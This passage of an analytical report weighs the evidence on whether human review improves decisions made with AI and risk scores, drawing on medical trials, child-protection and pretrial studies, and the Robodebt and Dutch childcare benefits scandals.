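All four trials compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, so they can show whether adding AI helps clinicians. Promises of human oversight imply that adding a clinician makes an AI safer, which these trials can't test. To test that, a trial would have to give both groups the same AI and add a defined human check to only one. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this and measured harm to patients.

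An earlier breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI both with and without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The ratio of these figures suggests that the radiologist added about 6% to what the AI found, though the margins of error overlap.

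However, no woman in ScreenTrustCAD depended on the AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists also read the scans, and that scans the AI flagged went to a consensus conference. The "AI alone" result therefore still relied on people to decide which of the AI's warnings to pursue.

Without a direct trial, doctors disagree about what the indirect evidence means. In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. It includes Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better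 than the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the problem partly to experts' distrust of algorithms and partly to the loss of skill from relying on them.

Clinicians' responses to the red alerts in Kenya are consistent with the point about distrust. Penda's first study fits less well with the point about lost skill. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from it. But the study lasted less than three months, so it can't rule out a later decline in skill.

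*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that nearly all the evidence in the essay by Emanuel and his co-authors comes from written cases and simulations. The essay exempts radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. One of the essay's authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) also doubts that clinicians work as a safeguard, but it objects that relying on them shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time. Suppose an AI flags a thyroid nodule that the doctor considers a harmless cyst. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

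In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign half of the scans that an AI rates as normal to a radiologist, leave the other half unread, and count the cancers that appear over the next two years. At PRAIM's rates, each group in a trial as large as MASAI would include about 31,000 such scans, and radiologists would find about four cancers among those they read. A difference that small would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the trial would have to be many times larger than MASAI.

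## Field studies in child protection, courts and welfare

The medical trials could not show what clinicians added to the AI. In two studies in public services, researchers randomly gave a risk score to some decision-makers and withheld it from others. They went further than the medical trials by also estimating what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone.

### A risk score for child protection teams

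Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied how one county in Colorado chooses which families to visit. Teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings, discuss each report and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

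The county gave its teams a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 based on the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. The score is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and leaves out the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of the records behind the score, and they were free to disregard it.

For 17 months, a computer randomly assigned newly reported households either to a group with scores or to a control group without them. If a team opened the tool for a household in the control group, no score appeared. The sample included 4,681 children. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

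Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Measure | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority hospital visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
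| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Index combining six measures of harm | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The 21% fall amounts to about 80 fewer injury admissions. The published margin of error implies a 95% confidence interval from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall.

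All six measures in the index improved, but none was individually significant at the usual 5% level. The combined index was significant, but Grimon and Mills had preregistered only its six parts, not the way they combined them. They had not preregistered the result for the worst 1% either. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but much weaker evidence about how much.

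For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to see it but the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as the control group, which supports the view that the effect was real.

This trial was more likely to detect a change in harm than the AI Consult trial in Kenya, because the harm it measured was more common.

### How the score may have helped

The total number of investigations stayed the same, and so did the share of high-scoring children whom teams investigated. Extra investigations of high-scoring children therefore don't explain the result.

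Teams seem instead to have become better at telling which children were in danger, whatever the child's score. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations, p < 0.1). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The investigators did not normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects which children the teams picked.

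Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. The benefits appeared almost entirely in harder cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes. The score may also have helped partly by reminding workers to consider the family's past, whatever number it showed.

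This arrangement made it harder for workers to mistake the score for a decision on the case, because they knew it left out the allegation, which only they had heard. The equivalent in the welfare department would be an AI that summarises a claimant's payment history and leaves the caseworker to judge the new deposit.

### Effects on Black families

Without the score, teams were much more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similar histories. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that this left more Black children in danger.

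These results come from only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. For a group that small, the margin of error on an investigation rate is about 20 percentage points either way, or more if several of the children are siblings. The trial could easily have missed an increase in harm among Black children.

The 2026 paper also corrects earlier versions, which reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. That result came from a problem with a software command. The estimated gaps still shrink by 50–80%, but the change is no longer statistically significant.

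### What the score would have done alone

State law requires teams to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial could not include a group in which the score decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated one. They ranked the control group's children by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%. This divides the children into four groups:

| Workers' decision | Score's decision | How the simulation fills in the child's outcome |
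|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Uses the real outcome |
| Leave | Leave | Uses the real outcome |
| Investigate | Leave | Assumes the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Leave | Investigate | Subtracts an assumed benefit of a visit from the real harm, and tries a range of benefits |

The third row favours the score because it assumes that no harm results when the score leaves out a child whom workers chose to visit. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the score alone across the realistic range of benefits, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because the simulation makes this assumption, the true advantage of having workers decide may be larger, but the trial doesn't establish that there is one.

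The simulation also uses a weak AI for comparison, because a score that ignores the allegation can't distinguish a report of a fresh injury from a complaint about a messy house. An AI that could use what the caller said might do much better on its own.

Grimon and Mills also considered a milder change, requiring teams to investigate every child with a very high score. In the control group, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1 standard deviations. Workers who were free to ignore the score had already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have helped.

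Relying on the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than workers' decisions did, with no sign that this would have done more to reduce harm to those groups.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in a similar tool shows what workers do when a score is wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its tool in August 2016. For a time, the software misread some records, often entering a zero where a family had a history, so it displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

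The county's highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of all cases with this label, and only 57% of those labeled by mistake. Workers were therefore more willing to resist the label when it was wrong.

However, workers resisted the label only somewhat more often when it was wrong. They declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about a third of all labelled cases, so the 43% can't be read as the share of errors they caught.

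Workers responded better to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

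A "correct" score is the one the model should have displayed, which could still be wrong about a child. But the investigators' findings suggest that workers had spotted real problems. In the 11 to 15 range, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several conditions that probably helped. Workers heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who have always had a score might not do as well. The study examined an unplanned fault after the fact, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

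Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and although workers successfully corrected cases, this doesn't seem to have led them to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed it if the screen had displayed the figures behind each score. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight was working but systemic oversight was not. An analyst who compared displayed scores with recalculated ones each week could have found the problem without waiting for anyone to notice a strange case.

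### A score that only morning teams could see

In a large county in the western United States, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found smaller effects that faded. The study used an unintended limit in the county's software. After the tool arrived in December 2021, it could display scores to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon.

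Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the low-risk families they did investigate to a gentler, less formal process. Their treatment of high-risk reports hardly changed. These effects weakened over time, even as teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned from the tool or stopped paying attention to it. These explanations have opposite implications, and the data can't show which is correct.

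The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The two sessions received different kinds of reports, so the tool may not have caused any of this gap. Researchers would normally subtract any gap that existed before the tool was introduced, a method called difference-in-differences. The paper describes its design this way, but also reports that such a design was impossible because unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period.

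For low-risk reports, the published estimates imply that using the tool cut the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points before adjustment, and by about 9 after adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. Differences that the county did not record could account for some of the remaining reduction.

Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies could investigate every high-risk report by default, unless the team overrides the default and gives reasons. The Colorado results give some reason to doubt that this would help much, because a compulsory rule there would have added little once workers had the score. The two counties may differ, so an agency could test the rule on a random half of its high-risk reports before adopting it for all of them.

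Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. Neither study tested whether a second, independent team would have reached the same decision.

### A judge with and without a score

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide what happens to people between arrest and trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation. The court either releases the person on a signature or requires cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out.

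Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. For a random half of them, the judge saw the score and the recommendation. The cash bail rates below follow from their published counts:

| Who decides | Cases | Share given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 943 | 25% |
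| Judge with the score | 948 | 26% |
| Score alone (calculated afterwards) | 1,891 | 36% |

The judge paid some attention to the recommendation but did not follow it automatically. The judge's decisions differed from it in 30% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 24% when the judge could. The judge still rejected 162 of the 335 recommendations for cash bail.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

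To find out who made better decisions, the researchers counted it as an error to release someone who then broke the rules, or to require bail from someone who would have followed them if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because it depends on what the person would have done.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 800 would behave if released. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of these 800, and with the score, 620. The judge has required needless bail from 200 people in one group and 180 in the other, a difference of 20. In practice nobody knows how many people would behave, but if the figure were 850 instead of 800, the numbers would be 250 and 230, and the difference would still be 20. Random assignment makes the unknown figure about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's number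 is subtracted from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They also found no sign that seeing recommendations helped the judge choose which ones to override.

The score alone is harder to assess, because it never decided a real case. The researchers calculated a best and a worst result for it. In the 943 cases without a visible score, the two sides disagreed in 284:

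- In 195 cases, the score recommended bail but the judge released the person. The outcome is known. If 80% of these people behaved (an invented figure), the score would have been wrong about 156 and right about 39, which is 117 more errors than the judge made.
- In 89 cases, the score recommended release but the judge required bail. The outcome is unknown. At best, the score was right about all 89, which reduces its deficit to 28 errors. At worst, it was wrong about all of them, which raises the deficit to 206.

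In this example, the score does worse than the judge no matter what the 89 people would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by also using data from cases where the judge saw the score.

The researchers found that the score alone would have required needless bail more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for violent crime was also clearly higher than the judge's. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

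The judge's advantage may come more from leniency than from insight. Only about 5% of the people in the data committed a new violent crime, so a rule that released everyone would probably have made fewer errors on this measure than either the judge or the score. The choice also depends on how bad each error is. Someone who can't pay bail may spend the night in jail, and a later ruling can't undo that. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour the judge even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as a violent offence.

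In Dane County, the judge's ability to reject the score made a real difference because the score was too harsh. But the judge did about as well without the score, so using it with the judge's corrections had no measurable benefit. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covers only one judge, and these are interim results. A preliminary analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

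In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, and also finds small changes, concluding that AI's effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most.

### Reviewers with nothing to add

The child protection workers and the judge could all use information that the score lacked. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with people who had no such advantage. The 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted how American school students had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw a short profile of the student and chose to receive an estimate from either an algorithm or another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate.

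Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, and others could adjust it. The first group chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points and made participants more confident in their answers. But it also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 percentile points to 18.0 (p = 0.04), counting estimates from both sources.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates they received, but they changed those with large errors less often (60%) than the others (64%). The changes they made to estimates with large errors were also smaller.

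This makes sense because the participants had only the student's profile, and the algorithm makes a large error when a student does far better or worse than the profile suggests. The participants also did not learn whether their earlier adjustments had helped.

The loss of accuracy was small. Most participants had no experience with American schools, and experts with better information might have improved the estimates. The increase in uptake is still a concern because it came from the power to intervene rather than any benefit of intervening. This fits Green's warning that human oversight can make people accept an algorithm without making it safer.

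### Robodebt: removing the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency removes a human check from a process that depended on it. The scheme used a simple formula, not machine learning. A royal commission investigated it and reported in July 2023.

The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, staff had usually investigated before claiming a debt, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency left that work to the recipient. If she did not supply the details, the system spread her yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

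Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$13,000. The formula would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

A person who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake at once. But recipients were now best placed to correct it, and some needed payslips from years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the agency's first letters left out the phone number of its dedicated helpline.

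The agency also ignored warnings about the method. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge these rulings, which were not public, and kept using the method on everyone else. No rule required anyone to act when the tribunal repeatedly rejected the method.

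The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. According to the Federal Court, it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". People had spent years in fear of debts they did not owe, and refunds could not undo that harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: checks without force

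In the Netherlands, human review of childcare benefit cases gave parents little protection. The tax authority pays the benefits in advance and can reclaim them later. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authority had treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Parents then had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

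The Dutch tax authority chose whom to check partly by using an algorithm that automatically marked some applications as risky. Staff then examined the marked applications. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had used applicants' nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

But much of the harm came from the rules and the people who applied them. The tax authority read the law as "all or nothing", so an official who saw that a parent had made an honest mistake worth a few hundred euros had no accepted way to reclaim only that amount. Staff also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. In the formula for errors prevented, a reviewer who noticed the injustice but could not overturn it would have a catch rate of zero.

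Escalation and appeals failed too. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such group, and an internal legal adviser recommended compensating them, but the tax authority did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The committee concluded that lawmakers, officials and judges had all failed the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

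Robodebt removed the person who would have checked the payslips, and Dutch officials worked under a rule that made their judgement irrelevant, so neither scandal shows how many errors a caseworker would catch with enough time, the original records and the power to cancel a claim. The inquiries do show that an appeal or a warning protects other people only if someone has to act on it. The invented welfare department could require its head of service to respond in writing within a month whenever a tribunal rejects its method, and to suspend similar decisions until then.
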